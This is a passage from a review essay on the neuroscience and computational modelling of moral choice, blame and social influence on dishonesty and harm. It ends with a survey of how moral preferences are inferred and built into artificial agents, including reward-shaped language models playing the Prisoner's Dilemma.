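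Different people took part in the two experiments, so the results don't show that inferring a peer's goal *causes* a person's own choices to change. Participants had also just spent 50 trials thinking about offers from the peer's point of view, so some of the change may have been a habit that would fade within hours.

### Separating a new valuation from mere copying

People who have watched a selfish peer might copy the peer and become readier to press the harmful button whatever the offer, or they might value the money more. Yu and colleagues used a drift-diffusion model, like the one for dirty money, to distinguish these two explanations. Copying would move the model's starting point, while a change in valuation would alter the weights on money and pain.

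Suppose someone's drift rate is 0.2Δm − 0.2Δs, with the thresholds two units apart and the starting point halfway between them. She is then indifferent both to £3 for 3 shocks and to £15 for 15 shocks. The two kinds of influence affect these offers differently:

| Change after watching the peer | Chance of accepting £3 for 3 shocks | Chance of accepting £15 for 15 shocks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
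| Starting point moves 20% of the way towards "accept" | 60% | 60% |
| Weight on money rises from 0.2 to 0.25 | 57% | 82% |

Shifting the starting point has the same effect on both offers, but changing the weight has a much larger effect when more money is at stake. Response times also help distinguish the two, since a shifted starting point makes people accept faster than they refuse.

The researchers compared models in which different parts of the process could change after participants encountered the peer. The next table shows how much each model improved on one in which neither the weights nor the starting point changed, after a penalty for extra parameters. The researchers treated a difference of more than 10 as meaningful.

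| What could change | Considerate peer | Selfish peer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 143 | 134 |
| Weights on money and pain | 228 | 218 |
| Both | 251 | 239 |

The changed weights therefore explained more than the starting point did, but the best model included both. People seem to have revalued the options more than they copied the peer. They gave others' pain more weight after the considerate peer and money more weight after the selfish peer. The other weight may also have risen in each case (with probabilities of 79% and 88%), so the results don't show that each peer affected only one weight.

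This method rules out blanket copying as the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out the copying of a rule. Someone who learned that the peer accepts anything above 25 cents a shock, and partly adopted that rule, would respond to the amounts much like someone whose values had changed.

Research on fairness suggests that people learn more than separate responses. In the experiments with a Teacher who rejected unequal offers, *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* found that a model in which people infer the Teacher's preferences fitted better than one in which they learn a response to each offer. A second experiment tested whether people would extend a preference to kinds of offer that the Teacher had not covered, and its results also supported the inference model.

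In the shock experiment, peers had more influence on people who already resembled them. After exposure to the considerate peer, the most harm-averse participants showed the largest increase in the weight they gave to pain, even though they had the least room to increase it. Regression to the mean would have produced the opposite pattern. People also recognised the considerate peer's influence better than the selfish peer's. Those who said the considerate peer had changed them more did show a larger change in the weight they gave to pain, but reports of the selfish peer's influence were not clearly related to the actual change.

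### Cheating among cheats

In *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation*, Benistant, Guigon and colleagues (2026) studied social influence with a game about lying. Participants in a scanner saw a die roll and reported it truthfully or falsely, and the false report always paid more. After 50 trials, they played two more blocks in which they also predicted other people's reports. In each block, these people supposedly came from a different group of ten. One group cheated 88% of the time and the other 22%. A computer simulated both groups, and participants met them in random order.

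The 31 participants in the analysis initially cheated on 55% of trials. This rose to 70% with the dishonest group, but the rate with the honest group was 60%, which was not significantly different from the initial rate. Both groups' behaviour differed from the participants' initial behaviour by about 33 percentage points, so the honest group's example was not more distant. Participants predicted the dishonest group's choices more accurately, but the effect remained after adjustment for accuracy.

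The evidence that cheating rose after the dishonest example is stronger than the evidence that honesty failed to spread. Participants always completed the block without a group first, so any tendency to cheat more as the session went on would have raised cheating in both later blocks. This could have hidden a reduction of a few percentage points from the honest example. Comparing the two group blocks with each other avoids the problem because their order was random, and participants' cheating differed by about ten percentage points between them. A block in which participants predicted something unrelated to honesty would show how much cheating changes with time alone.

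The two influence experiments compare as follows:

| | Yu and colleagues | Benistant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Example | One peer | A group of ten |
| After a bad example | 31% less money wanted per shock | Cheating rises from 55% to 70% |
| After a good example | 38% more money wanted per shock | No significant change from 55% |
| Best description | New weights and a new starting point | Old weights and a learned bias |

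### Four models of contagion

Benistant and colleagues describe the value of cheating as the extra money it brings (Δm), weighted by how much the person cares about money (α), plus a fixed moral cost (δ, which is usually negative). They then compared four ways in which the dishonest group could change this value:

| | Fixed within a block | Changes with learning |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences shift | α and δ take new values | α and δ move towards the group's estimated values |
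| Valuation gains a bias | αΔm + δ + θ | αΔm + δ + γP(others cheat) |

Here θ is a constant bias, P(others cheat) is the person's current estimate of the probability that the others would cheat on the same trial, and γ measures conformity. With the honest group, the model subtracts γP(others are honest) instead.

The learned bias best described the 28 participants in this analysis. The researchers estimated a probability of about 90% that it was the most common of the four in the population. Average γ was 0.47 with the dishonest group and close to zero with the honest one.

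Suppose someone with the average parameter values (α = 0.235, δ = −0.727 and a softmax β of 2.82) could gain €4 by cheating. Alone, she would cheat 65% of the time. She would cheat 78% of the time if she thought there was a 50% chance that the others would cheat, and 86% of the time if she thought the chance was 90%.

Learning accounts for the smaller part of this increase. Benistant and colleagues report that people could predict the groups accurately after about ten trials, which left little time for a gradual change to show. The model allows a separate γ for honest and dishonest groups, so it describes the difference between them but doesn't explain it.

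They conclude that seeing others cheat biases how people value cheating but leaves their own preferences alone. The equations don't separate bias from preference as clearly as those labels suggest, because adding a constant bias θ has exactly the same effect on behaviour as reducing the moral cost δ by the same amount. If others' cheating made people feel less bad about cheating, one could call that effect either a bias or a changed preference. The experiment can distinguish a changed weight on money from an added bias, and a constant bias from one that follows learning, but it can't determine whether someone's conscience has become more lenient.

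The participants' reports suggest that some of them changed their moral views. Ten of the 31 said that cheating in the game had seemed immoral at the start but not at the end, and three more said they had gone from having no opinion to thinking it was not immoral. But participants were asked about both points only after the game, and some may have been justifying what they had done. The learned-bias model still fitted best, both for the 13 who reported a change and for the other 18.

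### Tracking other people's dishonesty in the brain

Across the whole sample, no brain region tracked the learned bias while people decided whether to cheat. But in the dishonest setting, activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex (LPFC) on both sides, and in part of the parietal cortex, correlated more positively with the bias in people who conformed less.

They interpret this as resistance to a dishonest norm. If people who resist a norm are also more aware of it, this interpretation fits the earlier finding that LPFC activity tracked how much others would blame a choice. But correlations across 28 people are imprecise, and the LPFC may simply have been responding to the money at stake. The estimated chance that others would cheat also depended on how much cheating paid, and once participants knew the group, most of the variation in this estimate would have come from the payoff. The analysis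 adjusted for response time and the participant's choice, but not for the payoff.

During the predictions, activity in the temporoparietal junction (TPJ) and the neighbouring posterior superior temporal sulcus followed the estimated probability of the answer people gave, but only with the dishonest group. The ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, responded to prediction errors. Benistant and colleagues found no evidence that the TPJ carried the bias during choice, and suggest that learning about others and being influenced by them involve different signals. This would fit separate processes that exchange information, but failing to detect a signal in so few people is weak evidence that it was absent.

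### One set of values or two

Benistant and colleagues' results on prediction are some of the best evidence for the shared calculation. Their participants seem to have started by assuming that others had the same α and δ as themselves and felt a fixed moral cost, as they did. The simulated players actually followed a formula in which the cost grew with the payoff. People apparently predicted others' choices the way they made their own. This is stronger evidence than a good fit in matched tasks, because the model that best fitted the predictions was the one that described the participants' own choices rather than the one that generated the behaviour they were predicting. However, the researchers could not recover the randomness of these predictions well from simulated data, so the finding needs a larger replication.

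People can use the same formula with different values. Participants in both influence experiments learned that others behaved quite differently from themselves, but moved only part of the way towards them or not at all, so they must have kept some record of the others' values separate from their own. In the blame experiments, the agent's character affected how people judged profit and pain, so their judgement depended on more than their own κ. Together, these results favour the view that people calculate in a similar way but with separate sets of values, and that what they learn about others influences how they judge and choose. The results count against a single κ that governs choice, judgement and inference.

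Neither influence experiment measured blame, and measuring it would provide a sharper test. Researchers could estimate each participant's price per shock from their choices and from their blame judgements, before and after the participant learns about a considerate peer. A control group would learn about a basketball player instead, to show how much the prices change with time and practice. Researchers would then truthfully tell half of the first group that most people are far less considerate than this peer, and all participants would choose and judge again.

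| | One κ for choice and blame | Separate values that influence each other |
|---|---|---|
| After learning about the peer | Both prices rise by the same proportion | The prices may rise by different amounts |
| After learning that the peer is unusual | Both stay where they are or both fall back | One may fall back without the other |

If the price people used when choosing and the price they used when blaming others moved together throughout, separate processes that used the same belief about what is normal could still explain the result. But if people went back to their old price when choosing and kept blaming others by the new one, a single κ could not explain the result.

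## Are these brain processes specific to morality?

Different processes can produce the same answers from the same information, so behaviour alone may not show whether choosing and blaming share a process. Brain evidence could help if researchers can tell which signals are specific to morality. A driver deciding whether to leave a note and a shopper deciding which coat to buy are both comparing options, so some of the same brain activity should occur in both.

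According to the neural common currency hypothesis, the brain values everything at stake in a decision, including money and pain, on a single scale, so moral choices would use the same processes as choices about what to buy. According to the social brain hypothesis, living in groups favoured the evolution of specialised processes for dealing with other people, and moral decisions depend on these. Both could be partly right, since specialised regions might work out how an act would affect other people and pass the result to a general system that compares options.

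Earlier brain scans did not settle whether these processes are specific to morality. *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* reports that the prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction (TPJ) responded more to moral questions than to factual or grammatical ones in some studies, and less in others. The moral and non-moral questions usually also differed in other ways, such as what participants saw on the screen or how much conflict they had to resolve.

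### Judging crimes and judging sizes

Ruida Zhu and four colleagues designed that study, published in October 2026, to remove such differences. Their 53 participants, all students in Zurich, first looked at 73 pictures of scenes such as robberies, domestic abuse and sports matches. They rated how serious a moral violation each picture showed and how much of a grey background it covered. In the scanner, they saw the pictures in pairs and had three seconds to pick one. In some blocks of trials they picked the worse violation, and in others the larger picture. Both kinds of block used the same pictures and buttons, so only the question changed.

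Zhu and colleagues' first task is a form of moral judgement, although they call it moral choice. Participants compared what other people had done, and nobody gained or suffered from their answers.

The researchers measured conflict as 100 minus the difference between the two pictures. Violations rated 70 and 42 have a conflict of 72, while violations rated 70 and 66 have a conflict of 96 and are much harder to tell apart. In the drift-diffusion model that fitted best, the drift rate is proportional to the difference:

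Drift rate = k × difference between the pictures

Here k measures how efficiently a person uses the evidence. Suppose k multiplied by the distance between the thresholds is 0.08 for one participant, with the noise set to 1. She will pick the picture she rated as worse 90% of the time when the ratings differ by 28 points, and 58% of the time when they differ by 4.

This version beat three others in both tasks, including two in which people needed less evidence as time passed. People who used evidence efficiently in one task tended to do so in the other (a correlation of 0.45), and people who were cautious in one tended to be cautious in the other (0.54). The researchers fitted the model separately to each person and task, so the fitting procedure could not have created these correlations.

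The brain activity was much less alike. The table shows what happened as the pictures became harder to tell apart:

| Region | Harder moral comparisons | Harder size comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Right TPJ, rear part | Activity rose | No significant change |
| Right TPJ, front part, and left TPJ | No significant change | Activity fell |
| Upper part of the lateral prefrontal cortex (LPFC) | Activity rose | No significant change |
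| Upper part of the medial prefrontal cortex | Activity rose | No significant change |
| Visual cortex | No significant change | Activity rose |

No region responded significantly to both moral conflict and conflict about size. In a direct comparison of the two tasks, the rear TPJ and the LPFC responded more positively to moral conflict. The difference in the medial prefrontal cortex was not significant, so that region's response may not be specific to the moral task.

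The right TPJ as a whole responded in opposite directions, but the opposite responses came from neighbouring patches that did not overlap. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people think harder about what others intended when two violations seem about equally bad, whereas an obvious difference in size draws attention. That would explain the pattern, but it is a reverse inference.

### One equation, two processes

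These results weaken one of the main arguments for a shared calculation. Judging crimes and judging sizes meet two of Yu and colleagues' three conditions (similar models and related scores). Yet few people would conclude that we recognise that a robbery is worse than a foul in the same way we recognise that one picture is larger than another. The drift-diffusion model fits both tasks because it describes almost any quick comparison between two options. So even though one equation fits choice, blame and prediction well in the shock tasks, this does not show that one process produced all three.

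This argument is weaker against the correlations across individuals in the shock tasks. Efficiency and caution describe how a person decides, and we would expect someone who is cautious about crimes to be cautious about sizes too. A correlation between harm aversion (κ) and blame is stronger evidence of shared moral values than a correlation between two measures of caution would be, because κ describes what a person cares about.

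Different brain activity does not prove that the calculations differ, either. Information about violence and information about size must come from at least partly different regions, even if one mechanism then compares the options in both tasks. The study offers some support for a shared mechanism, because activity in several regions, including parts of the LPFC and the insula, rose with response time in both tasks. These regions could contain that mechanism, but their activity could also reflect attention and effort, which increase in any slow decision.

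Zhu and colleagues conclude that their findings support the social brain hypothesis. The findings do support some kind of specialised processing, but the size task was neither moral nor social. The researchers sensibly avoided questions about the gender or race of the people in the pictures, because such cues can influence moral judgements, but this leaves open whether the rear TPJ responds to moral conflict or to any hard question about people. Asking which picture shows the closer friends would help to distinguish these possibilities.

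The study is also a weak test of the common currency hypothesis, which is about value. Participants had nothing to gain from a large picture, so they had little reason to put size and wrongness on one scale. But the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) and the striatum, which are often active in studies of shocks and lies, did not respond significantly to conflict or to the severity of the chosen violation. This suggests that they were active in those studies because people were weighing morality against money, rather than because the decisions were moral.

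### The regions that moral tasks have in common

Pooling many studies can show which brain regions respond reliably across different moral tasks. In *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts*, Junjun Fu and three colleagues pooled 50 imaging articles. Twenty-two used dilemmas (713 participants), and 28 used simpler cases, such as judging whether it is wrong to kill for money (755 participants).

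They used activation likelihood estimation. Imaging papers report the coordinates of the points where activity differed most between conditions. The method replaces each point with a small cloud of probability, since its true location is uncertain, and adds up the clouds from all the studies. It then tests where they overlap more than they would if the points were scattered at random.

Both kinds of task reliably activated the upper medial prefrontal cortex, the TPJ on both sides and the precuneus, a region towards the back of the brain that responds when people think about themselves or recall their past. The paper also lists the vmPFC as shared, but the dilemma studies on their own showed no significant activation there. Several "shared" areas are also larger than the corresponding areas for either kind of task, which is impossible for a true overlap. The list appears to describe all the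 studies pooled, so it is safer to treat only the regions found in both sets of studies as shared.

Fu and colleagues compared the shared map with maps for other topics in a large database of imaging studies and found that it resembled the maps for thinking about other people's minds. This resemblance fits the idea that moral judgement relies on general social abilities such as inverse planning.

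The simpler cases activated the vmPFC more reliably than dilemmas did, and dilemmas activated the TPJ and the upper medial prefrontal cortex more reliably. Fu and colleagues connect the first pattern with quick, emotional evaluation and the second with conflict and reasoning about minds. However, participants answered questions about their own action ("Would you…?") in 28 of the 30 comparisons from the dilemma studies, and about someone else's in 24 of the 32 from the other studies. The difference between hard and easy cases may therefore partly be a difference between choosing and judging. The two sets of studies also used different control tasks, and the statistical threshold for these differences was lenient.

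The paper describes an earlier meta-analysis by Garrigan and colleagues that directly compared making moral decisions with evaluating other people's acts. Making decisions activated the precuneus and part of the temporal lobe more than evaluation did, and no region was more active during evaluation. That suggests the two share much of their brain activity, but the decisions were mostly answers to hypothetical questions.

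### Harm, betrayal and disgust

The shock tasks involve only physical pain, but people also condemn many acts that hurt nobody physically. In *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology*, Hopp, Amir and colleagues (2023) scanned 64 people while they judged several kinds of wrongdoing. The study started from moral foundations theory, which holds that people have separate moral intuitions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty.

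In the task that Dolan (2023) describes in *New neuroscience research provides fascinating insights into the mystery of moral cognition*, participants read short descriptions of acts that violated one of these foundations and rated how wrong each act was. For comparison, they also rated acts that were odd but not immoral, such as eating cereal with water instead of milk.

A common set of regions, including the TPJ and the upper medial prefrontal cortex, was more active for every kind of wrongdoing than for the odd acts. But the finer patterns of activity differed enough for a computer program to identify which kind of violation a person was judging. In a release from UC Santa Barbara, Frederic Hopp, who led the study, says this is possible only because the foundations elicit distinct activity. The results fit the view that general processes for understanding people handle many kinds of moral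 content, and they do not support the idea of a single moral area.

The successful decoding is weaker evidence for separate moral *systems*. A story about betraying a team and a story about a disgusting act differ in their words, the scenes they bring to mind and the emotions they arouse. A program might also be able to tell harmless stories about teams from harmless stories about bodily functions. To show that the moral part of the processing differs, researchers would have to train the program on stories about some topics and test it on stories about other topics that involve the same kind of violation.

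Brain activity also varied with participants' politics. Liberals responded more strongly to violations of care and fairness, and conservatives to violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity. This could reflect inborn differences or years of practice in caring about different things. Either way, a model fitted to choices about shocks may describe some people's morality more completely than others'.

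### When the vmPFC is damaged

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested six people with damage to the vmPFC on both sides. All six had normal reasoning but little empathy, embarrassment or guilt. They answered the same 50 questions as twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve with no brain damage.

The patients answered much like everyone else when the question wasn't a moral one, and when the harm was indirect, as in diverting a trolley. Like everyone else, they also rejected acts such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. The groups differed when a direct and disturbing harm would serve the greater good, as in smothering a baby to save several people. In these cases, the patients' odds of agreeing to the harm were about five times those of the comparison groups.

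Kahane and Shackel (2008), in *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias?*, objected that many of the dilemmas did not set the greater good against a moral duty. Five moral philosophers sorted them and found that fewer than half did so. One, for example, asked about pushing an unpleasant boss off a building to be rid of him. In a reply published alongside the objection, Koenigs and colleagues re-analysed their data using the philosophers' classification. The table shows how often each group agreed to the proposed act:

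| Conflict | vmPFC damage | Damage elsewhere | No damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater good against duty (15 dilemmas) | 71% | 49% | 51% |
| Self-interest against duty (9 dilemmas) | 6% | 10% | 2% |

The main result therefore holds under the critics' own classification. Six patients is a very small sample, but later lesion studies cited in *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* found similar results. In one of them, the patients also lacked the bodily response, measured by skin conductance, that might normally deter people from agreeing to harm.

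It is less clear whether the damage changed the patients' moral judgements. Koenigs and colleagues asked "Would you…?", which invites people to predict their own behaviour. *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* (Kahane and Shackel, 2010) cites an experiment that asked participants both whether the acts in cases like the footbridge were wrong and whether they would do them. 69% called the acts wrong, but only 8% said they would do them, so at least 23% thought the acts were not wrong and still expected not to do them. The patients might likewise have held ordinary moral views while feeling less reluctance to act.

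Other evidence suggests that vmPFC damage does change people's moral judgements. According to the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, people with this damage judge acts mainly by their outcomes and neglect the agent's intentions, so they judge accidents and failed attempts abnormally. This is more than a weaker reluctance to act, because the patients are judging what someone else has already done.

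Damage to the vmPFC also affects decisions outside morality. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. People with vmPFC damage reject unfair offers unusually often, even though this costs them money. Koenigs and colleagues attribute these rejections to poorly controlled anger, but they attribute the patients' agreement to harm in moral dilemmas to a lack of social emotion. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that the tasks also differ because the game involves real money and the dilemmas have no consequences.

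Researchers also disagree about what the vmPFC contributes. One theory is that it combines emotional reactions and expected benefits into an overall value. In *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, Hu and Jiang (2014) argue that if this were all it did, people with vmPFC damage would be influenced directly by their emotional reactions and would refuse harm *more* often. They propose that the vmPFC also helps to produce moral emotions and adjust them to the situation. Their argument assumes that emotion can influence decisions without the vmPFC. If emotional reactions affect decisions only after the vmPFC has combined them with other considerations, the first theory also predicts what Koenigs and colleagues found.

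Treating the vmPFC as a single unit may be part of the problem. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, 25 people with vmPFC damage chose between resting and making an effort to earn rewards for themselves or someone else. They were less willing to work for the other person than healthy people and people with damage elsewhere in the brain, and they used less force when they did. But damage nearer the middle of the vmPFC made people less helpful, while damage further to the side made them more helpful than patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. The vmPFC patients were also less sensitive to effort in general, which again suggests that the region has functions that are not specifically moral.

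Damage to a region outside this supposed moral network can also change people's answers to dilemmas. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* reports that people with damage to the hippocampus, which is best known for its role in memory, agreed less often than healthy people to harm someone directly for the greater good. Answering a dilemma depends on abilities that people also use for many other purposes, so a change in the answers is not enough to identify a moral process.

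### Harm aversion in disease and under drugs

The κ model allows a more specific test because it separates harm to others from harm to oneself. In *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy*, Phan, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave the choice task to 43 people with dementia. Twenty-three had a form of frontotemporal dementia that often leads to lying, stealing or other antisocial behaviour, and 20 had Alzheimer's disease.

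The people with frontotemporal dementia were less averse to harming others, by 0.33 on the κ scale after adjustment for age, sex and general cognitive ability. They were also less averse to harming themselves, by almost the same amount (0.32). Among all 43 patients, those with lower κ for others had thinner cortex in the right vmPFC and the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex. Their relatives also described them as more callous and more likely to break rules, but not as more aggressive.

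These findings connect κ with behaviour outside the laboratory, which the experiments on healthy people largely did not. But they don't show a specifically moral loss. κ for others was not linked significantly more strongly to behaviour and personality than κ for oneself was, and a low κ could also mean that money had become more attractive. The patients knew that nobody would receive any shocks, so some may have taken imaginary pain less seriously.

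Drugs can also change κ. Crockett and other colleagues reported in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm in Moral Decision Making* (2015) that the antidepressant citalopram, which increases the action of serotonin, made healthy people more averse to harming both themselves and others. Levodopa, which the body converts into dopamine, reduced hyperaltruism. Neither drug changed how painful the shocks felt. Citalopram seems to change how people value harm in general, whereas levodopa changed the difference between how they value harm to themselves and harm to others, which is closer to a moral effect. These results don't show how either drug affects blame.

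### Do psychopaths judge normally?

If some people judge normally but behave very badly, judgement and choice must be at least partly separate. The usual example is psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness and a lack of guilt. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) found that psychopathic offenders gave much the same answers to moral dilemmas as other people.

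Later work casts doubt on the view that psychopaths' moral judgement is intact. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012), in *Psychopathy increases perceived moral permissibility of accidents*, found that psychopathic offenders were more lenient than other offenders towards people who had caused harm by accident. The psychopathic offenders seem to have given less weight to the victim's suffering, as one would expect if the same lack of concern affected both conduct and judgement. Studies of small groups can also easily miss a modest difference, so finding none in answers to dilemmas is weak evidence that judgement is intact.

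A man who has often been in court may call theft wrong only because he has learned that other people do. To test whether he applies that standard to himself, researchers could compare the payment per shock at which he stops blaming others for having someone shocked with the payment at which he would do it himself. Phan and colleagues' results suggest that the second amount would be low in callous people, but they did not measure the first.

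### Scanning all three activities

The main imaging studies of shocks and lies each cover only part of the comparison between moral choice, judgement and inference. Crockett's team scanned participants only during choice, Liu and colleagues during choice and judgement, and Benistant and colleagues during choice and prediction.

A fuller experiment would scan the same people while they chose between money and shocks, blamed someone for such choices and learned to predict someone else's choices. Researchers could train a program to recognise how many shocks an option involves from brain activity during choice, then test it on activity during blame and prediction. If the program still worked, that would suggest that the brain represents harm in a similar way in all three tasks. Any task with numbers on the screen might produce the same result, so participants would also need to learn about and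 evaluate something non-moral, such as another person's skill at basketball.

Researchers would then have to interfere with the regions involved. Some have already done this to the right TPJ with magnetic stimulation. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which disrupting the region made people attend less to an agent's state of mind and judge more leniently. Zhu and colleagues cite another in which stimulation affected how people resolved conflicts between money and altruism. The region therefore seems to matter for both judgement and choice. But the two studies used different people and different tasks, so the stimulation may have disrupted one shared process or two separate ones.

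## Building artificial agents from models of moral cognition

Engineers can decide whether a machine chooses and judges by the same process, whereas psychologists have to find out whether people do. Engineers can give the machine one set of values for both tasks, or connect one part that judges to another that chooses. Most designs so far reproduce only one part of what people do.

### Inferring what people value

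Kim and colleagues designed their 2018 model to infer people's moral weights from a few answers each. The answers came from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. In one scene, the car can drive on and kill three elderly pedestrians who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the child and two adults inside it. By October 2017, more than 3 million people had given over 30 million answers. These are judgements, because visitors say what the car should do and have nothing at stake. A car could then use the weights inferred from them to choose.

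The scenes contain twenty kinds of character. The model represents each kind by 18 abstract features, such as being old or being a doctor, instead of learning a separate value for each kind. The value of an outcome is the sum of the weights for everyone it saves, and the softmax rule turns the difference in value between two outcomes into a probability.

Suppose a woman gives each human life a weight of 0.6, adds 0.5 for a child and subtracts 0.4 for anyone crossing on red. Swerving would save two adults who are crossing on red, worth 0.4 in total, and staying on course would save a child in the car, worth 1.1. The model gives a 33% chance that she will tell the car to swerve. If the adults were crossing on green, the chance would be 52%.

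Each visitor typically answers only 13 questions, which is too few to estimate 18 weights reliably. The model therefore assumes that a person's weights vary around the norm for their group, such as a country. Suppose the average weight on children is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2. One visitor's answers alone give an estimate of 1.1, with a standard error of 0.4. Combining the two gives an estimate of 0.62, close to the norm. If more answers cut the error to 0.1, the combined estimate would rise to 0.98. The model also learns which weights are correlated, so evidence that someone values infants highly raises its estimate of how much they value pregnant women.

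Kim and colleagues tested the model on groups of 4 to 128 people drawn from a sample of 10,000. They fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. Abstract features, individual weights and group norms each improved the predictions. Without group norms, adding more people didn't help, because the model couldn't use one person's answers to predict another's.

Kim and colleagues also looked at how long 1,727 American visitors took to answer. People were slower when the model put the chance of swerving close to 50%, as it would for the woman when the adults are crossing on green. This supports the model only weakly, since people are slower at almost any close comparison. The researchers suggest using response times in the inference itself. A quick answer would indicate a strong preference, and a slow, surprising one might be a mistake rather than a sign of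 bad values.

The best argument for this design is that it needs little data and produces weights anyone can inspect. However, Kim and colleagues tested it only on more scenes of the same kind, and they left open how a car should combine the values of people who disagree. The model also trades every consideration off against the others. Several members of the team later studied rules, which people often don't treat that way.

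### Judging when to break a rule

A machine will make mistakes in unusual situations if it always follows its rules, and in situations unlike its examples if it learns from examples. People cope better with exceptions. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) examines this ability by asking people when it is all right to jump a queue.

The analysis covers 301 people, each of whom read about a queue at a deli, a bathroom or an airport security check. In one of the 25 scenarios, a customer who has dropped his spoon wants to ask for another without waiting. Participants said whether skipping the queue was acceptable. They also rated how much better or worse off it would leave the queue-jumper and the people waiting, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same.

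Agreement varied by degrees across the scenarios, so people weren't applying a simple rule. Even the more refined rule "you may skip the queue if you don't want what it is for" couldn't explain the pattern. The answer to "what if everyone did this?" correlated most strongly with acceptability. How much worse off the people waiting would be also mattered, but the benefit to the queue-jumper had no detectable effect, unlike the Decider's profit in the shock task.

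Awad and colleagues take the first of these results as a sign that people consider what everyone could agree to. But the question was about how much better or worse off people would be, so it also measures consequences, on a larger scale. A scenario in which people would benefit on average but some would refuse to agree could distinguish between these explanations.

To put these judgements into a machine, the researchers extended an existing way of representing preferences, the CP-net. A CP-net can record that someone prefers red wine to white if the meal is meat, but not how they assess the situation. The extended version, called a SEP-net, has three layers:

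- Scenario variables describe the situation, such as the place and the reason for jumping the queue.
- Evaluation variables estimate its effects, such as how much the last person in the queue loses.
- Preference variables give the verdict.

A direct link from scenario to verdict represents a quick rule, and a link through the evaluations represents slower thinking. The airport seems to have a direct link, because verdicts there differed from those in the bathroom queue although none of the evaluations differed significantly. But the reasons for jumping the queue also differed between the two places, so the location may not explain the difference in verdicts.

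Planning programs usually take preferences as given and search for a series of actions that satisfies them. Awad and colleagues want to connect the SEP-net, which models judgement, to choice by translating people's judgements about rules into the notation these programs use. Besides deciding whether it may skip a queue, a delivery robot could then compare ways of doing so, such as asking the cashier a quick question between customers, and pick the one people would mind least. This was still future work in the 2022 paper. The SEP-net would also need to handle probabilities, because its standard form gives one preferred answer even where people are evenly split.

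### Adding a moral term to the reward

An agent that learns by reinforcement repeats whatever earns reward, so a designer can influence its choices by changing what it is rewarded for. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, did this with a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Their model played repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects.

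The table shows the points for each combination of moves, along with two of the moral rewards. The utilitarian reward is the two players' total. The other subtracts a penalty if the agent defects against a player who cooperated in the previous round. I set the penalty at 3 points and assumed in the last column that the other player had cooperated in the previous round.

| Agent's move | Other player's move | Points (agent, other) | Utilitarian reward | Points with penalty |
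|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0, 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4, 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Defect | Defect | 1, 1 | 2 | −2 |

In a single round, a selfish agent gains one point by defecting, whatever the other player does. A penalty of more than one point for defecting against someone who cooperated last time therefore makes cooperation the better choice. If the other player defected last time, no penalty applies and the agent does better by defecting. The utilitarian agent always cooperates, so a persistent defector can exploit it, earning 4 points a round while the agent earns none. A third moral reward consists only of the penalty, so the agent has no reason to prefer either move after the other player has defected.

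Models of people contain similar terms. The utilitarian reward gives another person's gains the same weight as one's own, and the penalty works like the fixed moral cost of cheating in Benistant and colleagues' die game.

Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma 2, a small model with about 2 billion parameters, to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. They labelled the moves "action1" and "action2" and didn't name the game, so that the model couldn't repeat what it had read about it. The model played against either another learning model or tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies the opponent's last move. After each batch of games, an algorithm adjusted the model to make highly rewarded moves more likely. The researchers report that the model learned moral strategies, that moral rewards could undo a selfish strategy it had learned earlier, and that some of the strategies carried over to other simple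 games.

It is harder to tell whether the model learned a value. Against a tit-for-tat opponent, always cooperating earns 3 points a round, while always defecting soon earns only 1, so a far-sighted selfish agent would cooperate too. The model was also instructed to say which move would achieve the highest possible score, even when the training rewarded something else. It may have learned to value the other player's points, or only which label to produce for this kind of table.

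The strongest argument for moral rewards is that they are explicit, so anyone can read the formula and object to it. Developers usually align language models by having people compare answers, which leaves the values implicit in thousands of ratings. The drawback of moral rewards is that someone has to write a formula for each environment, and few real situations have numerical payoffs to base it on. The same team's follow-up, *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), considers combining predefined rewards with ones learned from people.

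Other researchers have changed the training method. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) avoids trial and error by calculating the best moves for a selfish player and for a morally motivated one, then training GPT-4o to imitate them. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that both projects stay within games and train only the final answer. It also points out that Tennant and colleagues' test games resemble the training game, which makes it hard to show that the model learned something general. Its own method also rewards the model's reasoning.

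### Learning from people's verdicts

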